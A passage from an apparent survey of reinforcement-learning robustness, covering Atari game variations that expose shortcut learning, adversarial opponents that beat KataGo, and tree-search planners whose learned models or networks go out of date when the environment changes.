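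The simplest example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height nearly always indicates where the ball is. The ball's position determines the right action, but an agent can use the height of the computer's paddle as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training without determining it. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

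To break the link, the researchers froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball behaved as before and stayed in full view, and the opponent was, if anything, weaker. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, DQN's from 19 to −15, and that of a recent DQN variant from 19 to −18.

### Agents and people on the same variations

The full study covered 17 games with 32 variations. The agents that played from screen images were trained with six methods: PPO, DQN, three relatives of DQN, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the image.

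To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online for 15 of the games, with one variation per game. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper reports 128 players in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers removed those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble.

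| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
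| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. After subtracting what random play scores in each version, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 games and PPO did on 13. IMPALA's 10 include Bowling, even though its raw score rose from 45 to 62, because random play scores 90 in the altered game.

Some policies did worse than random play. In River Raid, a flying game, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368 when only the colours changed, while random actions earn about 1,476.

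The smallest drops came from SCoBots, agents that extract the objects on the screen and choose actions with a decision tree. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affect an agent that receives a list of objects, but changes to gameplay still affected these agents, and every object-based agent scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies. A small drop can also reflect a low starting score. Two of the object-based agents scored 38 and 21 in Breakout both before and after the paddle and ball changed colour, whereas PPO had scored 391 before the change.

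### Shortcuts, missing points and unfamiliar pictures

An agent that suffers an avoidable loss may have relied on a shortcut, or its network may have failed because the altered screen looks unlike anything in its training. Results from Breakout help separate the two explanations. When all the blocks turned red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than before, and DQN also held its score. When the paddle and ball turned red, both agents' scores fell to 4. In these tests, the unfamiliar colour therefore lowered scores only when it changed the two objects the agents had to locate.

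In Kangaroo, agents fail for a different reason. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way also earns points, and trained agents mostly punch monkeys. Removing the enemies makes the climb safe, but it leaves an agent that never learned to climb to the joey with no learned way to score. As in CoinRun, the agents failed to learn the intended goal, though they had found a good way to score under the original rules.

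In their earlier study, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO on each variation from the start, which provides a useful control. These agents had far less training (10 million frames), and as few as three people played each game.

| Variation | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the variation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −12.6 | 18.1 | −12.2 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 1.9 | 82.2 | −12.8 |
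| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

(All scores are from the altered games.)

In Pong the regret is about 31 points out of a possible 42, measured against an agent that uses the same algorithm. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with people, who play both versions of Pong badly and did no better on the altered game than the agent whose score had collapsed. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the human scores show that much better play was possible than the retrained agent found. That agent also scored 0, so using it as the baseline would suggest no regret.

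The human study also has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last and nobody played the original a third time, so part of the improvement may come from practice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, which a frozen policy cannot do. The instructions may have helped too, since players could read on an example screen for Freeway that all the cars had stopped. The study therefore shows that people found the altered games easy, which is enough for the argument, but it does not separate their robustness from their adaptation.

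Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest exception, because people also did worse in the altered game. Their scores above random play fell by 37%, compared with 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had memorised a safe route. The new layout does not appear to be much harder, at least for a learning algorithm. In the control, PPO scored 2,228 when it trained on a different maze and 2,312 when it trained and played on the original one.

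IMPALA stayed above the human level on average across the altered games, so not every agent collapses under every change. But "human level" here means the scores of professional testers in the original games, and some variations offer more points. In the altered version of Asterix, random play earns 2,063 points instead of 219, and IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Blüml and colleagues attribute IMPALA's advantage to how it gathers data and updates its policy, but they didn't test this.

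The choice of games probably matters more. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 16 of the full 32 variations, compared with two-thirds of those 15. The variations also have no common scale of difficulty. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel and replacing a whole maze each count as one change, so the number of failures doesn't measure how much change a policy tolerates.

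Later work has mostly reused the test. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates two agents on 25 variations of Breakout, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses altered versions of 13 games. The study closest to a replication is *JAXtari* (2026), by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they could edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory. They trained PPO on 15 of the games and tested it on altered versions, and its scores fell under most of the changes, including many simplifications. Because these games run on new code, the original result is unlikely to have been caused by overwriting the emulator's memory. They also warn that some modifications alter the objective or the best policy,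 so not every drop is a failure to generalise.

### When training without noise works better

In the HackAtari control, PPO trained on the variation beat PPO trained on the original in seven of nine cases, and both scored 0 in the other two. By contrast, *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where a policy does better if it trains in a different environment from the one where it will act. The paper compares these cases to a tennis player who prepares for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors.

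They built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variants in all, and computed the full table of transition probabilities. They then added noise to it:

P_δ(s′ | s, a) = [ |S| P(s′ | s, a) + δ ] / [ |S| + Σ δ ]

|S| is the number of states, and δ is a random number for each transition, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Moves that the rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping across the board, now happen occasionally.

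The researchers trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, then tested both in the noisy one. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, a related algorithm that updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents. In many of the variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The same happened with some changes that were not random noise. For example, agents trained against randomly wandering ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that had trained against them.

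The effect can arise only because the agents trained with noise had not found the best policy for the noisy game. Using them as the retrained baseline would give the agents trained without noise negative regret.

Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in what the two agents explored. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the agents had visited. The noise-free agent did as well or better when this share was small, while the agent trained in the noisy game did better when it was large, as in one Pac-Man maze. The averages for Pac-Man and Pong support this explanation, but the reported correlations do not, at least as the paper defines them. The explanation implies a negative correlation between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agent's advantage, yet the paper reports positive correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The researchers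 may have computed the advantage with the opposite sign from their definition.

Noise may also slow learning. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9. Without noise, an agent can rank them after trying each once. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every outcome, an agent that has tried each action 20 times will still rank them wrongly about 38% of the time. An agent that learned the ranking without noise keeps its advantage as long as the noise doesn't change which action is better.

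The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper shows the rewards only as curves, and with 500 agents in each group, even a small difference is statistically significant. The main results come from learners without neural networks, and Bono and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning as an open question. Packer and colleagues sometimes saw the reverse in their control tasks, where training on varied physics produced a better policy for the fixed default task than training on that task alone. Both results suggest that a training environment affects how well an agent learns, apart from how closely it resembles the test. Neither result is a reason to leave out a change that alters the right action, such as a frozen opponent in Pong.

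### Opponents found by search

Packer and colleagues drew their altered environments at random from chosen ranges, and the HackAtari researchers picked theirs by hand. Researchers can also test a frozen policy by searching for conditions that make it fail. In a two-player game, they can leave the rules unchanged and vary the opponent, because the opponent is part of the environment.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for opponents that would beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and searching about 64 positions per move is enough to make it superhuman. One opponent won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search, 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move,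 and 72% when it searched 10 million.

These opponents play Go poorly and lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo because it misjudges certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones and lets them be captured. People can learn the same strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it. The loss is clearly avoidable, since human players handle such positions without difficulty. The shift is large if measured by how much the games differ from those KataGo played against itself, but modest if measured by how hard they are for a person.

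KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the weakness to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained it to resist the latest opponent and then produced a new one. For the third, they used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, in case that type caused the weakness.

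| Version of KataGo | Opponent | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, extra examples | Updated | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, extra examples | New, using another weakness | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more examples | Updated again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
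| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |

Each of the first two defences worked against the opponents it had trained on. The version trained on extra examples defended well against the original opponent, and the version from the nine rounds beat the earlier opponents in nearly all its games once it searched a little. New opponents still beat both versions, usually with ring-shaped groups that varied from the earlier ones in ways a person would barely notice. The opponent that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version took less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The new type of network had the same weakness, so the old design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

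The defences lowered opponents' win rates at high search settings and increased the computation needed to find a successful opponent. But the strongest network tested, from May 2024, still lost more than half its games to an opponent prepared for it. The results do not show how later networks would perform.

### What a worst case implies for the average

A policy's average score depends on how often each condition d occurs:

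average = Σ p(d) V_d

A terrible score in one condition is almost no evidence about this sum unless p(d) is known. If the fatal positions came up by chance in one game out of 100,000, they would lower KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents by at most 0.001 percentage points. KataGo remained far stronger than any human professional throughout these experiments, and its defeats are no evidence that its average play is poor. Nor should a high average be taken as evidence that a policy has no such failures.

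Tests on sampled conditions measure only how a program performs under conditions sampled the same way. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row against randomly chosen opponents, a researcher can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of games against opponents chosen the same way. It could still lose every game against an opponent outside that group.

Searching for opponents that beat a fixed policy gives only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case win rate. One opponent won 72% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting is at most about 28%, and a better opponent might push it lower. A search that finds no winning opponent proves much less, because it may have been too short or covered the wrong strategies. For example, the defended versions of KataGo would have seemed safe if they had been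 tested only against the old opponents.

The worst case deserves more weight when an opponent can choose conditions that exploit a policy's weaknesses. Weather doesn't depend on a walking robot's weaknesses, so the robot's average performance over likely weather is a sensible guide, with some attention to rare but serious failures. But a human who has learned KataGo's weakness can bring about the losing position in game after game, however rare it used to be, so KataGo's average result against that player moves towards its worst case.

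## Planners that search with a wrong or outdated model

KataGo lost to its prepared opponents even though it had a perfect model of Go, whose rules had not changed. Its search failed in positions that its neural network evaluated incorrectly. A planner's choices depend on both its model and whatever guides its search, and a change in the environment can make either outdated.

### Tree search and AlphaZero's selection rule

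Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a new node. The search repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. From the root, it follows branches down the tree, picking one at each node by a selection rule, until it reaches a node with an untried action.
2. It adds a new node for that action.
3. It estimates the new node's value. Plain tree search plays random actions in the model and adds up the rewards. AlphaZero uses a trained value network instead.
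4. It passes the estimate back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every node on the way.

The agent then takes the action that the search visited most often from the root.

AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, follows the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulated futures that began with action a. π(a) is the probability that a trained policy network assigns to a. N is the number of visits to the current node, n(a) is the number of those visits that continued to a, and C is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. That term is large when π(a) is high and n(a) is low, and it shrinks as n(a) grows. An older rule, UCT, uses no policy network, and its second term is C√(ln N / n(a)).

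Suppose the traveller's bridge has rotted, but both networks were trained while it was sound. The value network still values the bridge at 0.95 and the road at 0.8, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After 16 visits to the root, 14 have gone to the bridge and one to the road. With C = 1, PUCT scores the bridge at 0.95 + 0.9 × 4/15 = 1.19 and the road at 0.8 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 1.00, so the next visit goes to the bridge. UCT scores them at 1.40 and 2.47, so it would send the next visit to the road.

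### Three faults with different remedies

A planner at the river could go wrong in three ways. Its transition model may still give the bridge a 0.95 chance of holding. Someone may have corrected the model but not the networks that guide the search, so the search still favors the bridge. Or the agent may have learned its model from trips by road, so its predictions about the bridge are little better than guesses.

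More search does not correct a wrong transition model, because it only brings the planner closer to the best plan for the environment the model describes. If the transition model is correct and only the policy and value networks are outdated, more search should eventually overcome their errors, since enough simulated failures will lower the average value of an action that no longer works. With a poorly learned model, more search can worsen the optimizer's curse, in which the planner tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates.

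### A maze whose openings move

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) isolated the problem of outdated networks by giving AlphaZero a correct model of a changed maze but keeping the networks it had learned in the original maze.

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with two horizontal walls, and each wall had an opening on the left or the right. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each step taken, so the shortest route of 14 steps gave a reward of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. An agent that had not reached the goal after 100 steps received no reward. The researchers trained ten networks for each of two mazes, moved one or both openings, and ran each network ten times in every altered maze.

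AlphaZero did worst when both openings had swapped sides, and even a fairly large search budget did not improve its score. Replacing PUCT with UCT, which removes the policy network's influence, helped in some of the milder changes, but the agent's score was still far from good.

The search keeps returning to the blocked path because the only penalty for walking into a wall is lost time. Each node in the tree represents a sequence of actions rather than a place, so each bump adds a new node for the same square, and the value network gives that node the same high value as before. Suppose the network gives the square in front of the closed opening a value of 0.6, and the best alternative is worth 0.5. Each bump multiplies the 0.6 by 0.95, so the alternative looks better only after four bumps in a row. The agent can also step away and come back, which creates many more such sequences, and a larger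 search budget mostly goes to exploring them.

Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

- Greedy search sets C to 0, so that the search always follows the highest average value. This may seem unwise when the values are wrong, but it produces deep paths, which sooner reach the point where the old plan fails. Standard AlphaZero also did best in the altered mazes with C at or near 0.
- Tree reuse keeps the part of the tree below the agent's new state after each real step. AlphaZero normally discards the whole tree and starts again.
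- Loop blocking removes any action that leads back to a state already on the same path.

With all three changes, the planner came close to the best possible score in every altered maze, even with a small planning budget. It used the same networks and model as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's poorer performance was avoidable and counts as brittleness.

Tamassia and Böhmer then removed one change at a time in the two mazes with swapped openings. Setting C to 1 lowered the score at small budgets but mattered less at large ones. Dropping tree reuse lowered it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Without loop blocking, the score stayed near zero at every budget. They also let a planner without loop blocking build a tree of 512 nodes, eight times the budget used in training, and its search still never got past the wall.

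Loop blocking is safe here because the maze is deterministic, so the shortest path never visits a square twice. On slippery ice, a step that fails once may succeed the next time, and a rule against returning to the same state would prune a sensible second attempt. In continuous environments, states almost never repeat exactly, so Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating states within a small distance as the same, but they did not test this. They also warn that tree reuse could hurt in an environment that keeps changing, because the saved tree would contain old predictions.

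The networks also had unusually limited input. They received only the agent's coordinates, so no amount of training would have let them detect a moved opening. A network that received the layout as input and was trained on many layouts might misdirect the search less.

### Learned models and unfamiliar plans

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its model together with its policy and value networks. The model converts the current observation into a list of numbers, updates that list for each imagined action, and uses it to predict rewards, values and the agent's own policy rather than the next image or board position.

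*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of the models MuZero learns on Cart Pole, deterministic Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout, using 20 to 30 trained agents per task. The environments never changed, so the study concerns plans that differ from the training data rather than changes in the environment.

The model predicted rewards for the agent's own policy almost exactly over a few steps, but the error grew with the length of the plan. The researchers then tested the model on every possible sequence of four actions, or eight on Cart Pole, and found that its reward predictions were less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents reached later, which limits how much planning could have helped the agents find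 those policies sooner.

To test how this affected planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model's predictions. They also ran the search without the policy network's guidance. This unguided search failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. On Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. With the policy network restored, planning did modestly better than the policy alone on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better on Breakout. The complete MuZero agent gained substantially from planning on all three tasks, but some of that gain may have come from its value network.

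The policy network helps MuZero by keeping the search among actions whose results the model predicts well. In the altered mazes, however, a policy network could keep AlphaZero's search on a blocked path. Weakening the policy network's influence can let the search discover that the old plan fails if the model is correct, but it will expose the search to the model's errors if the model is accurate only for familiar actions. After a shift, a planner with a learned model may face both problems, because its policy favours the old plan and its model was trained on little data about the new one.

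### World models after a change in dynamics

Many recent planners also use learned models that predict a compressed description of the next state, called a latent state, instead of an image. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested one of these in *JEPA-TTT* when actions started to have different effects. They trained a model for each of four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, turning a two-jointed arm, and reaching towards a cube. They then altered each task in two ways, keeping the goal and camera view the same. One change rotated the pusher's commands by 90 degrees, and another delayed the robot arm's commands by a step and sent them to the wrong axes.

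The planner sampled 256 action sequences, predicted the outcome of each, and moved its sampling towards the best 32, repeating this for six rounds. It then carried out the first five actions and planned again. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with two scores where there were two changes.

| Task | Before the change | Frozen model | Adapted model, best score | New model trained after the change |
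|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.27 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.63 |
| Two rooms | 0.80 | 0.56, 0.21 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Two-jointed arm | 1.00 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.76, 0.69 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Reach a cube | 0.64 | 0.26, 0.17 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Average | 0.679 | 0.267 | 0.678 | 0.761 |

After the dynamics changed, the average score with a frozen model fell from 0.679 to 0.267. A new model trained on 3,000 episodes under the changed dynamics averaged 0.761, so the tasks had not become harder for a planner with suitable data, and almost all of the drop was avoidable. In some cases the frozen model predicted a higher score for the worse of two plans, and the planner chose that plan.

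JEPA-TTT corrects the model while the agent acts, without using rewards. It compares each predicted latent state with the one that follows and updates only the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions. After 500 episodes, prediction error had fallen by 83% on average. A PPO policy that kept training on the true rewards for the same number of episodes reached an average best score of only 0.307.

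The adapted planner's average of 0.678, an apparent full recovery, combines two opposite results. The planner ended well above its low original score on block pushing, but on the two-jointed arm it stayed far below both its original score and that of the newly trained model. The figure also uses the best of ten evaluations for each change, which favours lucky ones. The average over all 500 episodes was 0.571.

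Most of the benefit came from carrying over what the model had learned from one episode to the next. In a matched test, Zhang and colleagues reset one version after every episode and let another keep its updates. The version that kept its updates reached 0.729, while the reset version reached 0.289, barely above the frozen model. One episode apparently contains too little experience to correct the model. The researchers did not test whether the adapted model still worked when the old dynamics returned. They ran each adaptation three times from the same pretrained model, so they did not measure how much the results would vary with a different one.

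### Four changes to the search itself

A planner can also change how it searches when its model is known or suspected to be wrong. Uncertainty-adapted search keeps the wrong model and trains a network to predict the model's errors, measured after each real move as the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states. The search then explores less where the network predicts large errors and gives less weight to results from those areas.

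Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, tested uncertainty-adapted search on small versions of three Atari games. In Space Invaders, they disabled the gun in five of ten positions. Plain search scored 18.4 out of 24 with a correct model and 16.3 with the old one. Uncertainty-adapted search scored 23.8 with the old model when the researchers told it exactly where that model was wrong. It beat plain search with the correct model because it avoided the positions where the gun failed, which saved much of its budget of ten search iterations per move. The method should help less when the model is wrong because something has improved, such as a resurfaced road. Kohankhaki and colleagues leave to future work the case where an agent must explore uncertain areas.

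Avoiding the faulty parts of a model is easier than repairing them. In a small grid with a newly blocked corridor, a simple network learned where the model was wrong well enough to guide the agent along the other route. A network of the same size trained to predict the correct transitions never led the agent to the goal. In *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*, Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024) present a planner that repairs only part of its model. When an observation contradicts the model, the planner marks the affected parts and runs experiments to relearn them.

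Policy-augmented Monte Carlo tree search (PA-MCTS) finishes its new search before combining the results with the old action values, which are given weight α. The old values therefore cannot guide the search down a path that is now closed, whereas AlphaZero's networks can.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson introduced risk-averse search in 2019. It looks a few steps ahead and assumes that the environment will change in the worst possible way at each step, much like the opponent in a robust MDP.

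Adaptive search starts out equally cautious, then learns the new transitions and becomes less cautious where it has enough data. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to estimate two kinds of uncertainty: how little the agent knows about an action, and how random the environment is. The search assumes the worst outcome until both are low enough, then samples outcomes from the new model.

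Luo and colleagues also show that constant caution can hurt performance. They prepared agents for Frozen Lake with a 0.7 chance of moving in the intended direction, then removed the slipperiness so that agents always moved as intended. This made the task easier, but risk-averse search with the old model scored 0, compared with 0.78 for adaptive search and 0.99 for plain search with the old model.

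### One unannounced change, six methods

Keplinger and colleagues used NS-Gym to compare three of these methods with plain tree search, AlphaZero and DDQN, a variant of DQN that does not plan. They did not include uncertainty-adapted search.

In Cliff Walking, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each fall, which sends it back to the start, and it gains 100 for reaching the goal. In Bridge, it gains 1 for reaching either of two goals and loses 1 for falling into a hole. The nearer goal has more holes around it. In Frozen Lake, the agent gains 1 for reaching the goal, and in Cart Pole, it gains 1 for every step that the pole stays up. On the first three tasks, the change altered the probability of moving in the intended direction, which had been 1 on Cliff Walking and 0.7 on the other two. On Cart Pole, it increased the pole's mass from 0.1. The change came after the agent's first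 decision, and the agent was not told about it.

| Task after the change | Plain search | AlphaZero | DDQN | Policy-augmented (α = 0.5) | Adaptive | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.82 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.98 |
| Bridge, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.92 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
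| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | −1,594 | −544 | −1,743 | −478 | −1,503 | −778 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.6 | −1,217 | 7 | −1,018 | −375 | −1,020 | −315 |
| Cart Pole, mass 1.0 | 601 | 441 | 136 | 120 | – | – |
| Cart Pole, mass 1.5 | 641 | 273 | 139 | 118 | – | – |

No method is best in every setting. AlphaZero is far ahead on Cliff Walking at 0.6 but last on Frozen Lake at 0.4. Plain search is at or near the bottom on Cliff Walking but best on Cart Pole. Every planner in the table has the highest score in at least one row of the full results, and DDQN is the only method that never does.

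Plain search's poor scores probably come more from using random play to estimate values than from an outdated model. On Cliff Walking at 0.6, it scored −1,163 with an up-to-date model and −1,217 with an outdated one. Near a cliff, an agent moving at random falls repeatedly and loses 100 points each time, so good and bad first moves get almost equally low value estimates. AlphaZero's value network avoids this problem.

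AlphaZero's score of 0.06 on Frozen Lake is also weak evidence of brittleness. A score of at least 0.67 was possible, so the loss was avoidable, but AlphaZero had probably never learned the task well. It scored only 0.39 at the 0.8 setting, where the ice was less slippery than in training and DDQN scored 0.91. The comparison gives no scores for the unchanged versions of these four tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the change made a planner worse or the planner was poor to begin with.

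The performance of adaptive search depends heavily on the setup. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, it had the best score on Cliff Walking in five of six settings, but it ranked near the bottom in NS-Gym. The two teams share several members, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The agent in the earlier study had prepared for slippery ground and searched for 30,000 iterations per decision, while the agent in NS-Gym had prepared for firm ground and searched for 3,000. The rules for slipping also differed.

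### Whether notice of a change helps

In a second set of tests, the planners received an up-to-date model after the change, and DDQN got 0.4 seconds of extra training. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that this notification generally improved most methods' performance, but their own tables do not support that for single changes. Counting each weight of policy-augmented search separately, the score was higher with notification than without it in 34 of 75 comparisons, lower in 37 and equal in four. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but some of the losses are too large for that. For example, on Cliff Walking at 0.4, policy-augmented search with α = 0.5 fell from −478 to −1,286 when it received the correct model.

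Notification did better when the environment changed over several decisions instead of once, raising 14 scores, lowering 10 and leaving 3 unchanged. The largest gains came on Cart Pole when the pole kept getting heavier. Plain search's score rose from 149 to 703, and the score for policy-augmented search with α = 0.25 rose from 109 to 1,392. Cart Pole has no random slips, so a corrected model predicts the next few movements almost exactly.

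On Bridge with continuous change, however, AlphaZero scored 0.60 with notification and 1.00 without it. One possible reason is that the updated model includes the current chance of slipping but not the increase at the next step. A planner using this model may choose the longer, safer route, which becomes more slippery along the way, while a planner whose model still has firm ground heads straight for the nearer goal.

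The perfect score is suspicious. The chance of moving as intended started at 1 and fell by 0.1 per decision, so even three moves in a row would all go as intended only 72% of the time (1 × 0.9 × 0.8). A perfect score therefore requires either a route on which slips do no harm or a mistake in the experiment, such as a change that never took effect.

The printed margins of error are not reliable enough to show which of the smaller differences are real. An episode of Frozen Lake scores either 0 or 1. If the margins are standard errors, as the tables label them, adaptive search's 0.67 ± 0.05 implies roughly 90 episodes and plain search's 0.11 ± 0.18 implies about three. Three episodes can't average 0.11, so at least one of the two margins is mislabeled. Where the margins do look consistent, adaptive search leads risk-averse search by 0.07 on Frozen Lake at 0.4, which is about the size of the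 uncertainty in that difference, and AlphaZero's lead over plain search on Cliff Walking at 0.6 is about 19 times its uncertainty.

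## Agents that keep learning when the environment changes

An agent that keeps learning after its environment changes can correct an outdated model or policy by itself, but only if its learning affects the decisions that the change made wrong. It may fail to correct them because its new experience covers only a small part of the environment, because old data outweighs the new, or because its network has lost some of its ability to learn. The agent's score alone doesn't show which of these problems it has.

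### A test with one changed reward

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to isolate the first problem. They adapted it from neuroscience experiments that distinguish habit from planning in people and animals. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, and no other step earns a reward. The test has three phases:

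1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains from starting points throughout the environment until it has learned the task.
2. T1's reward falls to 1, while T2 still pays 2. Every training episode now starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave.
3. The rewards stay the same, but the agent again trains throughout the environment.

The change affects one reward but reverses the best policy almost everywhere. The first version of the test used a 25-by-4 grid and a discount factor of 0.97. At that discount, a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps, because 0.97²² is just above one half. From most squares, the agent should therefore head for T1 in phase 1 and for T2 after the change.

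By the end of phase 2, T1 gives a reward of 1, T2 gave 2 when the agent last went there, and the routes are the same. An agent with an accurate model and a good planner can work out from what it has already seen that it should go to T2. A trial-and-error learner can't, because it has not revisited the squares where its old values lead to T1.

### LoCA regret and its replacement

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much training an agent still needed in phase 3. They paused the training at regular intervals and started test episodes about halfway between T1 and T2. Their measure is

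LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ_train

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in test i that reach T2 within a time limit, and Δ_train is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent is tested every 500 steps and its shares are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and then always 1, its LoCA regret is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) × 500 = 850. LoCA regret is measured in training steps, unlike ordinary regret, which is measured in lost value.

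On the grid, a planner that recomputed all its values after every step had a LoCA regret of 0, even when it learned its model at a tenth of the usual rate. The trial-and-error method SARSA had a LoCA regret of about 14,900.

The researchers then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and T2 required the car to nearly stop at the bottom. MuZero's LoCA regret was 2,240 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for SARSA. So MuZero made some use of what it learned in phase 2, but it still needed retraining on a simple task. PlaNet, which searches for action sequences in a learned model, could not solve even the unchanged task, so it received no score.

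In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) replaced LoCA regret with a yes-or-no test. LoCA regret depended heavily on the time limit and on where the test episodes started. In a random environment, even a perfect policy sometimes ends at the wrong point, so its LoCA regret would not be 0. Their main objection was that phase 3 lets the agent see the whole environment again. Almost any learner can improve under those conditions, and it improves faster with a good representation or better exploration. A LoCA regret above 0 therefore shows that an agent failed to adapt in phase 2, but its size is a poor measure of the agent's use of a model.

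Under the new test, an agent is adaptive if its average return comes close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2, with test episodes starting throughout the environment. If it does well only in phase 1, it is non-adaptive. If it fails phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is now optional and is mainly useful for checking whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

### Three methods that differ only after the change

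Wan and colleagues showed that the difference between an adaptive agent and a non-adaptive one may be small. They compared three methods on the grid. Each method learned a table of transitions and rewards and updated one state's value per step.

| What the model predicts | Whose value the agent updates | Adapts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
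| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

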